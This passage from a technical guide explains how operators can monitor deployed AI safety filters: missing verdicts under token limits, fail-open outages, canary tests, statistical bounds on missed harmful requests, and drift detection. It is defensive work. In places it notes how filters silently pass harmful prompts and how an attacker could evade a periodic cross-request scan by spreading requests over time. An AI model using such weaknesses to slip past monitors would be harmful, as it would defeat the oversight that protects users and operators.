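A filter can also reply on time without giving a usable verdict. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b did this on about a fifth of prompts. The operator's software still has to handle such a reply, and programmers often assign it a default score without considering the effect on safety.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the danger of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. Leong limited the number of tokens the models could produce, which is a common way to save money. At 16 tokens, none of the models gave a valid score for any prompt, because the hidden reasoning they do before answering used up all the tokens and left the answer empty. At 500 tokens, they gave valid scores for 99% to 100% of the prompts and perfectly separated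 the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

Leong's software scored empty answers as 1, meaning unsafe. In an earlier screening of 31 models, 12 seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong first suspected their training, but the main reason was the token limit. If the default had been safe, the software would have passed every harmful prompt that got an empty answer, without any error message.

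A token limit that works for harmless prompts can be too low for harmful ones. For o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with added attack text needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, while only 13% of the harmful ones got a score. Leong can't say how much of this difference comes from the harm itself, because the harmful prompts were also longer and contained the attack text.

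An average over all requests can easily hide such a failure. If the invented chatbot's filter had the same rates of valid scores, it would return a valid verdict on 99.6% of all requests but on only 13% of harmful ones. With a detection rate of 95% on that 13%, it would catch about 12% of harmful requests. An operator should therefore measure missing verdicts on harmful test items as well as on ordinary traffic.

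Raising the token limit doesn't always help. Even with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and the necessary limit varies with the model and its instructions, so operators have to find it for their own setup.

The software should also reject any score outside the allowed range. Two harmless prompts in Leong's data had stored scores of 5 and 1,945 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the software had misread the models' replies. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a filter failure, and the operator can then apply its rule for outages.

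### Failures that nobody notices

Filter outages happen at large companies. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, sells a filter for AI products called AI Security for Apps. On October 27, 2026, its detection of unsafe topics began to fail intermittently. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) shows that the company was investigating by 16:31 UTC and listed the problem as identified three minutes later. The notices omit how many requests were affected and whether unchecked ones went through, so a customer would need its own logs to find out.

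Another Cloudflare service, AI Gateway, failed to scan some prompts correctly for sensitive data on May 26. The incident lasted 21 minutes, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026). Faults can last much longer. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes a fault in the company's system for detecting automated visitors, which isn't an AI safety filter. Cloudflare closed that incident on May 18 after finding that the fault had affected some customers since before April 1.

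If a product fails closed, users will quickly complain about an outage. If it fails open, they see a chatbot that works normally, so the operator may not find out until its next check. Let λ now stand for the number of such failures per year, and let *T* be the time between checks in years. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two checks and therefore lasts about *T*/2. The share of time without protection is then

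unprotected share ≈ λ*T*/2.

The table shows the result for one complete failure a year. For the invented chatbot, each day of failure adds 950 misses.

| Time between checks | Unprotected share of the year | Extra misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.2% | 14,400 |
| One week | 1.0% | 3,300 |
| One day | 0.14% | 475 |
| One hour | 0.006% | 20 |

The estimate assumes that failures are rare compared with checks, that every check detects a failure and that repairs take no time. If repairs take an average time *R*, the share becomes λ(*T*/2 + *R*). With daily checks and a repair time of half a day, the share doubles from 0.14% to 0.27%. When repairs take at least half as long as the interval between checks, halving the repair time helps at least as much as checking twice as often.

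The usual check is a **canary test**, in which the operator sends a known harmful item through the live system to see whether the filter reacts. In Google's test for Model Armor, the operator sends a prompt that breaks the rules and confirms that the response names Model Armor as the reason for the block. Without that confirmation, the operator could mistake the model's own refusal for a block by the filter.

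One successful canary test doesn't rule out an intermittent fault like Cloudflare's. If a filter fails on 10% of requests, a single test has a 10% chance of detecting the fault. With one test a day, the fault would last 9.5 days on average before a test detected it. Twenty tests in a row would have an 88% chance of detecting it, assuming the failures are independent.

A canary test also covers only the route it takes. The operator needs separate tests for each app, region and language, and for answers and tool calls as well as questions. The operator can easily test the check on answers by adding a made-up word to the filter's word list and asking the model to repeat it. But this shows only that the word list works. The classifier could still be down, so the operator should also use items that only the classifier would catch. It also helps to send a harmless item for each harmful one, since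 a filter that blocks everything would otherwise pass the test.

On a busy product, a gap in alerts is another warning sign. The invented chatbot normally gets more than seven alerts a minute, so two minutes without one would be very unusual at normal traffic. A product with a thousandth of the traffic gets about 11 alerts a day and can easily go several hours without one, so it depends more on canary tests. Neither method detects a gradual loss of accuracy well, because a filter can keep raising alerts and blocking obvious test items while it misses more of the subtle ones.

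## Estimating how much harmful content gets through

A canary test can show that a filter is running, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter misses. The filter on the invented chatbot passes 989,060 requests a day, and 50 of them are harmful. Nobody reviews those 50, because they raised no alert. A reviewer reading passed requests at random would find about one miss in every 19,800, which would take 660 hours at two minutes per request.

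User complaints are a poor way to estimate how much harmful content gets through, since someone who asks for harmful content and gets it has little reason to report it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the amount of rule-breaking content that people saw on the image-sharing platform Pinterest.

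The operator could also calculate the misses from the filter's detection rate in tests, *d*:

misses = harmful requests caught × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

A filter that catches 950 harmful requests at a detection rate of 95% misses 50. But the rate may differ on real traffic. For the self-harm detector that Zhang and Ren studied, it fell from 96% in testing to 36% in company logs. If a filter caught 950 harmful requests a day, it would miss about 40 a day at the first rate and about 1,690 at the second. Someone has to check what the filter passed to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

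### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose reviewers read *n* passed requests, chosen at random, and none is harmful. If a share *p* of all passed requests is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the **rule of three**. The table applies it to the chatbot.

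| Requests read, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Upper bound on misses a day | Review hours | Chance of a clean sample with 50 real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,890 | 10 | 98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 100 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 21% |

After 100 hours of reading without finding a miss, the operator still can't rule out 990 misses a day. The filter catches 950 harmful requests a day, so its detection rate could be as low as 49%.

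The bound also rises with each miss that reviewers find in the sample, from 3/*n* with none to about 4.7/*n* with one and about 6.3/*n* with two. A sample of 30,000 would probably contain at least one of the chatbot's 50 misses, so even 1,000 hours of review would usually give the operator a bound above 99.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful request they read. If they recognize only 80%, the operator has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 990 to about 1,240. The bound covers only traffic that went through the filter, so the operator has to separately sample any requests that took another route.

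### Looking where misses are likely

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on requests that the filter almost flagged. The sample then no longer represents the traffic, but the operator can correct for this if it knows each request's chance of selection. Each miss found counts as one divided by that chance:

estimated misses = Σ 1/π*ᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the misses found and π*ᵢ* is the chance that request *i* had of entering the sample. If reviewers read one request in five, for example, each miss they find counts as five.

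Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful requests that the chatbot's filter missed are among the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores. Reviewers read 2,000 of those 10,000 and 2,000 of the other passed requests.

| | Passed requests | Real misses | Requests read | Each miss found counts as | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 5 | 8 |
| All others | 979,060 | 10 | 2,000 | 490 | 0.02 |

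The method works well for the highest scores. Reviewers find about 8 misses, which gives an estimate of 40 misses with a 95% interval from roughly 20 to 80. A simple random sample of 2,000 passed requests would usually have contained no misses.

For the other requests, a single day's estimate is nearly useless. Reviewers will almost always find nothing, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/2,000 of 979,060 requests, or about 1,470 misses. On about one day in fifty, they will find one miss, and the estimate will jump from 0 to 490. Only an average over many days would be close to the true figure of 10.

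Lowering the bound for these requests to 100 would take about 29,000 labels with no misses among them. At 2,000 labels a day, that is about two weeks of work, and the result would be an average for the whole period.

The operator doesn't know in advance whether most of the misses have high scores, and often they won't. For example, the small classifier that Majhi and colleagues tested was confident that most of the attacks it missed were harmless. An operator can instead rank passed requests by another model's score, or take extra samples from languages and features where the filter did badly in tests. But every passed request needs some chance of being selected, because the estimate can't include misses that reviewers had no chance of seeing.

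### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that has used weighted sampling every day for over a year. It estimates what share of all views on Pinterest went to posts that broke a given policy. Pinterest's enforcement had not stopped these posts before users saw them, so the figure measures what got through.

Each day, the system draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to

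views × (risk score + a small constant).

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The constant gives even a post with a very low score some chance of selection. A language model then labels each sampled post, following a prompt that policy specialists have reviewed. If *C* is a post's number of views, *p* its chance of selection on each draw, and *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

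estimated share = Σ(*C* × *Y* / *p*) / Σ(*C* / *p*).

This is the same correction as for the chatbot, except that posts with more views count for more. A chatbot request happens only once, so *C* would be 1 for every request.

Sampling with the risk score, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. The system still typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. According to Dobi and colleagues, labelling by language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

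They also tested the design on simulated data. When they made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the 95% interval became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores widened it more. With the scores raised to the fourth power, the interval was almost three times as wide as with the plain scores, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. A few posts with a tiny chance of selection then dominated each estimate, much as a single miss that counts as 490 would for the chatbot.

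Before Pinterest uses the measure for a new policy, it compares the language model's results with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. The difference must fall within a tolerance set for that policy. Once the measure is in use, people check a random part of the daily sample, and the team regularly retests the model on posts that specialists have labelled.

The majority verdict of three human reviewers is a better standard than a single reviewer's verdict. Measured against the specialists' labels in two policy areas, its F1 score was about 3 points higher. The majority verdict of three language models had an F1 score 1.8 points below the single reviewer's in one area and 0.6 points below in the other. Individual models varied much more. In one area, Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate was 14 points below the single reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it.

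**The bias that remains.** Even a good labelling model makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, its false alarms matter far more than its misses. If *r* is the model's detection rate, *f* its false alarm rate and *s* the true share of violations, then

measured share = *r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*).

With a true share of 0.1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the truth. An operator that knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

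*s* = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, so false alarms could make up nearly a tenth of the violations in an uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues say these false alarms are mostly borderline posts, not plainly harmless ones. They don't publish the shares or the tolerances, which Pinterest treats as confidential, so outsiders can't work out how large the bias is.

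The problem would be worse on the invented chatbot, where only 0.005% of passed requests are harmful. A labelling model with the same error rates would find 45 of the 50 harmful requests that got through, but it would also wrongly label 989 harmless requests as harmful. The total would be 1,034, about twenty times the true number. To correct it, the operator would need to know the model's false alarm rate very precisely. If the operator believed the rate was 0.08% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected estimate would still be about 270 instead of 50.

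A quicker remedy is to have people check everything the labelling model flags. In a random sample of 30,000 requests that the filter passed, the model would flag about 31, which a reviewer could check in an hour. Reading the whole sample would take 1,000 hours. The check removes false alarms if the reviewer judges correctly, but it can't find harmful requests that the model also missed.

The labelling model may miss many of the same harmful requests as the filter if both are language models. Yang found that pairs of language models often missed the same harmful actions, so a labelling model that detects 90% of all harmful requests may detect a much smaller share of those that the filter missed. The operator should measure the labelling model's detection rate on known misses, such as harmful test items that the filter passed.

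### When people may not read the text

All these methods require someone to read at least a few user messages, which privacy rules or contracts may forbid. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft tested whether a second model could estimate when a filter is wrong without a person reading the text.

The researchers ran three open filters on 13 public datasets and recorded whether each verdict was right. A second model, which they call a correctness model, was given each text and the filter's verdict and predicted whether the verdict was right. In each test, they gave the correctness model examples from 12 of the datasets and tested it on the 13th. This imitates a move from test data to unfamiliar traffic, but they had no live traffic to test the correctness model on.

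The best results came from GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, with ten worked examples in its prompt. A correctness model that labeled every verdict correct would be as accurate as the filter, so the table shows the improvement over that baseline.

| Filter | Filter's accuracy | Best correctness model's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 26 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 11 |
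| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 14 |

These gains are less surprising given that, once the filter's verdict is known, predicting whether it is right amounts to deciding whether the text is harmful. GPT-5.4 was in effect labelling the text again, and it is a much larger model than Granite Guardian, which missed 59% of the harmful items. An operator that can afford to run a model that large on all its traffic might do better to use it as the filter.

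The gains may also be smaller on ordinary traffic. With Granite Guardian, even the most consistent methods improved on the filter in only 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset with no harmful items, and most of what a chatbot receives is also harmless. The filters were wrong on about a third or more of the test items, whereas only 1 in 19,800 requests passed on the invented chatbot is a miss. False suspicions there would probably far outnumber real misses.

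Some of the smaller correctness models gave a probability that each verdict was right, but even the best of these models had an average calibration error of 0.21. Averaging its probabilities would give a poor estimate of the filter's accuracy. The models were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be right. When Faulkner and colleagues used Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, to rank the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard, the top fifth were right about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. They conclude that CorrectGuard is useful for ranking verdicts but not necessarily for estimating a filter's overall accuracy.

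A ranking is enough for weighted sampling, because errors in the ranking make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The operator still needs labels for the sample, though. If nobody is allowed to read the sample, the operator has to rely on a model's labels and can't measure that model's error rates on the operator's own traffic.

Some privacy rules prevent models as well as people from reading the text. For these, the researchers turned each text into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros and added random noise to make the original hard to reconstruct. The correctness model then gained little or nothing. The change ranged from a loss of half a point with Qwen3Guard to a gain of 3 points with gpt-oss-safeguard.

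### Who may see the logs

The company that makes a filter may have no record of what the filter let through. Under **zero data retention**, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it, Anthropic doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning the response. It can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't look back for harmful content the filter missed.

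In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so the company needs stored records to connect them. The company also needs these records to detect the use of stolen passwords and access keys, since a thief's individual requests may look ordinary.

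Many companies in regulated industries found the models difficult to use under the new rule because such companies often strictly limit who may see legally privileged documents, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that customers objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Anthropic never explained why it needed 30 days.

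Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, 2026. It divides the work among the parties as follows:

1. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers using the Mythos and Fable models must still keep them for 30 days.
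2. Anthropic's software scans the stored records from time to time for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs of stolen credentials. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud provider runs the software.
3. If the software finds something suspicious, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents, which include the type of harm and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or answers.
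4. The customer's security staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

The real-time filters continue to work as before, and the scan can catch some of what they miss.

Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't read the conversations behind it. The company says in its announcement that human review of flags is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under the new system, it depends on its customers for the results of that review. If customers report some kinds of cases more reliably than others, Anthropic's estimate of the false alarm rate will be wrong. Its staff also can't read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much misuse the software misses.

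Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, from the product documentation, that the system writes the records to storage the customer owns, but in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. The records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. Yet Abdullahi says that the customer's staff review the flagged transcripts. Presumably they use the identification numbers to find the conversations in the customer's own logs. If so, a customer without readable logs would have little to investigate and couldn't sample its unflagged traffic.

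Customers also have limited information about the scan. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how long a period the software examines at once, and an attacker could escape notice by spreading requests over a longer one. The period can't exceed the 30 days of storage, but it may be shorter. Anthropic also gave no detection rate or false alarm rate in the announcement, so customers can't tell from it how many alerts their staff will have to review, or how likely it is that a month with few alerts had little misuse.

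An operator that wants to count misses can't rely on the number of Safety Cases. Even if every case were real misuse, the count would leave out whatever both the filters and the scan missed. The operator would instead need its own readable logs and staff with permission to read a sample of them.

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026, after private tests with companies including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) lists four supported platforms: Anthropic's own developer platform, its version on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come. In its September announcement, Anthropic also promised support for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for its Claude Enterprise subscription, but neither is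 on the list.

Coverage is incomplete even on the supported platforms. According to Exame, on Anthropic's own platform the system covers requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch job results and sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts. A customer whose riskiest work runs through those agents could set up the system correctly and still have no monitoring of that work across requests.

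OpenAI also offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Metz reports that the company is testing a stricter arrangement, private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them.

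## Noticing that performance has changed

Collecting enough labels to estimate how much harmful content a filter misses can take weeks, and the filter may get worse in the meantime. So operators also watch signals that the system already records without labels. Microsoft's monitoring dashboard, for example, shows the share of requests its filter blocks over time for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. It also shows how severe the flagged content was, including content the filter didn't block.

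| Signal | What a change can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | More harmful requests, more false alarms or a changed setting | Which of these happened, and whether misses have risen |
| Distribution of scores | New kinds of traffic or a new version of the filter | Whether the verdicts are still right |
| Retries after a block | False alarms, if users are rephrasing harmless questions | Whether they are instead trying to get a harmful request through |
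| Appeals | False alarms that users care about | Misses, and false alarms after which users gave up |
| Latency (response time) | Overload, an outage or longer inputs | Whether the verdicts that arrive are right |

When most alerts are false alarms, an operator learns little about misses from the block rate. The invented chatbot's filter raises 10,940 alerts a day. If its detection rate fell from 95% to 50%, misses would rise from 50 a day to 500, but alerts would fall by only 4%, to 10,490. Ordinary differences between weekdays could easily hide that drop. If the false alarm rate also rose from 1% to 1.05%, the filter would raise slightly more alerts than it did originally.

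Operators learn more from the block rate when they break it down by language, route and user. Microsoft's dashboard can list the users whose requests the filter blocks most, provided the operator sends an anonymous identifier with each request. The operator can then tell whether a rise comes from one persistent user or from many.

### Changes in scores and changes in accuracy

A filter's scores can change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a chatbot's users start writing more crime fiction, and the typical score of a harmless request rises from 0.02 to 0.08. If the filter blocks only requests that score above 0.5, it may give the same verdicts as before.

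Misses can also rise while scores stay nearly the same. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a small classifier on older reader comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. Its average score fell by only 0.0007, and the share of comments it flagged fell by 0.1 percentage points. A measure of changes in wording also stayed well below its alarm level. But the share of all test comments that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 percentage points, to 7.7%.

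The detection rate may not have fallen much. The researchers had set the threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the older data, and the classifier caught 84.5% in the newer data, so part of the rise in misses may have occurred because toxic comments made up a larger share of the newer data. An operator without labels still wouldn't have noticed the extra misses, because the measures that changed relied on human labels. For live traffic, Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes for these labels, such as delayed reviews or disagreements between models.

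A filter that reads the main model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's linear probe, can also become less accurate without being changed itself, because an update to the main model can change that activity. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such an update by adding noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents texts. The AUROC of a simple toxicity classifier that read these embeddings fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its wrong verdicts.

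This doesn't show that a typical update would break a filter. The researchers describe the disturbance as about 2% of an embedding's length, but their formula adds random noise to each of the embedding's roughly 900 numbers separately, for a total of about 60% of its length. They also acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. Their advice to test the filter on labelled data after every model update is still sensible, since average confidence is a poor substitute for that test.

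### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Comparing average scores can miss a change in which some scores rise and others fall. The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** compares the whole distribution. To use it as a monitor, an operator follows four steps:

1. Save a set of scores from a period when the filter worked well. This reference stays fixed.
2. Take the most recent scores, for example the last 100. As each new score arrives, drop the oldest one. This is the sliding window.
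3. For every score *x*, calculate the share of reference scores at or below *x* and the share of recent scores at or below *x*.
4. Find the largest gap between the two shares and raise an alarm if it exceeds a chosen limit.

In symbols, the largest gap is

*D* = max*ₓ* | *F*recent(*x*) − *F*reference(*x*) |,

where each *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, and the recent ones are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. The table compares the two sets at some of these values.

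| Score *x* | Reference scores at or below *x* | Recent scores at or below *x* | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 0.04 | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is 60 points, so *D* = 0.6. With so few scores, this is weak evidence of a change. Two random samples of five from the same traffic would differ by at least that much about 36% of the time. With 100 scores in each sample, a gap of at least about 19 points would occur only 5% of the time.

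That 5% applies to a single comparison, but a sliding window makes a new comparison with every request, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those gaps.

### How well the test detected changes

Leong tried the monitor on four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller ones. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. There were five kinds:

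- reworded harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, a variety of English from Singapore
- long texts with a harmful passage inside
- attack prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with machine-generated attack text added

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a separate, unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream. The other 13.2% of runs failed because it raised an alarm before the change or on the unchanged stream.

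The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. It was about 24 prompts for one of the small classifiers on the public attack prompts, and 94 prompts for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish. An operator that replaces its filter should therefore measure the monitor's performance again.

The main caveat is that Leong constructed the changes. The streams switched at a single point from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far more abrupt change than most products experience. As he points out, this tests whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A filter that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would also have triggered the alarm. His software also cut every prompt off after 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only harmless text.

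The monitor did badly when the classifier was wrong. Leong collected 22 attack prompts that had fooled one of the small classifiers. Most of them scored about as low as harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

The monitor also needs a large change in traffic to work reliably. In a simulation, its detection rate reached 80% only when about 20% of the traffic had changed. A **cumulative sum**, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 requests. But Leong's results conflict on how often it raises false alarms when harmless traffic varies. The false alarm rate reached 100% in one run and stayed near 7% in another.

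Even 4% is far above the 0.1% of the invented chatbot's traffic that is harmful. If the filter suddenly gave all harmful requests low scores, the gap between the two distributions could grow by at most 0.1 percentage points. The operator would need about 3.7 million scores in each sample, or nearly four days of traffic, to distinguish a gap that small from chance. Ordinary changes in the harmless requests would almost certainly cause a larger gap. A score monitor on all traffic therefore couldn't reliably detect even a complete failure on harmful requests.

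### False alarms from the monitor

The monitor can raise false alarms separate from the filter's. Leong's monitor did so in 2% to 9.5% of runs of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. The invented chatbot receives 1 million requests a day, or 2,000 batches of 500, so even the 2% rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day.

The monitor's false alarm rate was higher when the harmless traffic was more varied. Leong mixed prompts from the original source with ordinary conversations, code and creative writing, and scored them with one of the small classifiers. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, even though he had removed the prompts that the classifier labelled unsafe. Recalibrating the limit on representative mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

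A product as busy as the invented chatbot receives 40 requests in less than four seconds, so its operator can wait longer for an answer. The operator could compare a random sample of 10,000 scores from each day with a sample from the same weekday in earlier weeks. With samples this large, a textbook limit would be about 2 points, and many harmless changes would exceed it. The operator should base the limit on the differences between past days when nothing went wrong.

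### When old labels no longer fit

An operator that knows its traffic has changed may be able to reuse its old labels, depending on whether the change is in the kinds of text, the prevalence or the right verdict. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in prevalence with changes in the right verdict. It uses a system that sorts customer-service requests by what the customer wants, so the data contain no harmful content. The system decides only when it is confident enough and passes other requests on. In the paper, "coverage" means the share of requests the system decides, not the share of traffic that reaches a filter.

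The system was meant to get at least 90% of its decisions right. When requests outside its scope rose from about 6% of the original data to 30% of traffic, a policy based on the old traffic got only 75.3% right.

They then corrected for the change by **reweighting** the old labelled examples to match the new mix. If one class of requests grows from 6% to 30% of traffic, each old example of that class counts as five examples, and each of the others counts as about three quarters of one. The operator recalculates the threshold from these weighted examples. With the exact new shares, 93.5% of the system's decisions were right, but it decided only 45.5% of requests. When a second classifier estimated how the mix had changed, the system decided 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those decisions were right, which was below the target.

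Likewise, if harmful requests on the invented chatbot became half as common, the filter's precision would fall from 8.7% to 4.5%. An operator that knows the new prevalence can recalculate precision without new labels, but estimating a prevalence of 0.1% takes many labels.

Reweighting can't help when the correct decision for the same content changes. If a harmless phrase becomes a slur, for example, the filter gives it the same score as before, and the old labels are wrong. The researchers simulated this by turning some of the system's confident, correct decisions into errors. After a 5% shift, fresh labels raised the share of its decisions that were correct to 91.3%, but the system decided only 51.7% of requests. After a 10% shift, it couldn't meet the target on any requests.

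Such changes are also hard to notice. In the same study, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Detecting a small change in an error rate requires many labels. If a filter's error rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, an operator would need about 540 random labels for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a single test.

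### Adding a few human labels to many machine labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct a larger number from a labelling model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = *M* + (*h* − *m*),

where *M* is the filter's error rate on a large sample according to the labelling model. On a smaller sample, *h* is its error rate according to people and *m* its error rate according to the model.

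Suppose that, by the model's labels, the filter was wrong on 3.0% of 10,000 requests. On another 500 requests, labeled by both people and the model, the error rate is 2.0% by the people's labels and 2.6% by the model's. The corrected estimate is 3.0% + (2.0% − 2.6%) = 2.4%.

The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the average error rate since launch exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate plus a tolerance. The operator sets the maximum probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds even if the labelling model is poor, though a poor model makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm. Methods without human labels can guarantee such a limit only if the filter's confidence is well calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues say is difficult to verify.

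An error rate averaged since launch is slow to show a change. If the rate is 2% for 100 days and then doubles to 4%, the average after ten more days is still only 2.2%. Starting a new average each month would reveal the change sooner, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The method was tested on image classification, language models and telecommunications, so its performance on a safety filter where harm is very rare is uncertain.

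### A monitoring schedule

An operator can combine frequent automatic checks with a smaller, steady supply of labels. The amounts below are for the invented chatbot.

| When | What the operator does | What this can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Every few minutes | Runs canary tests and checks latency and missing verdicts | Outages and broken connections |
| Every day and after every update | Runs the same few hundred labelled items through the filter | A change in the filter or its settings |
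| Every day | Compares block rates and scores with earlier weeks, by language and route | A change in traffic |
| Every day | Labels 100 random alerts and 400 of the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores | A change in precision, and more misses close to the threshold |
| Every month | Has reviewers relabel 200 old items under the current policy without seeing the old labels | A change in the right verdict |

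The text of the fixed test items never changes, so a clear change in their scores must come from the filter or its settings. If scores change on live traffic but not on these items, the traffic has probably changed. The operator needs to add new items regularly, because old ones can't show how the filter handles new kinds of harm.

The 500 daily labels take about 17 hours of review. If the filter's detection rate halved and four in five misses still had high scores, misses would rise from 50 a day to 525, and reviewers would find about 17 of them a day in the high-scoring sample instead of one or two. Reviewers would also confirm four or five of the 100 alerts instead of about nine, but the operator would need about a week of labels to be fairly sure of that drop.

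The operator needs both samples because reviewers would confirm just as few alerts if harmful requests had become half as common, but they would then find fewer misses among the high-scoring passed requests, not more. Neither sample would reveal new misses with very low scores, so the operator also needs to label some of the remaining passed requests.

When an unlabelled signal triggers an alarm, the operator should rerun the fixed test items and have reviewers label extra requests from the language, route or user group where the change appeared. The alarm alone is a poor reason to change the filter, which may still be working well. If the labels confirm a loss of accuracy, the operator can begin a repair. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) found in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a repair may not require retraining the filter.

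## Changing a filter that is in use

Some losses of accuracy come from the connection rather than the filter, so an operator should first confirm that all traffic still reaches the filter and that its settings are the intended ones. If both are true, the operator has five main ways to repair the filter, which the table lists from cheapest to most expensive.

| Repair | What it can fix | Main cost or limit |
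|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many misses or too many false alarms | Reducing one kind of error increases the other |
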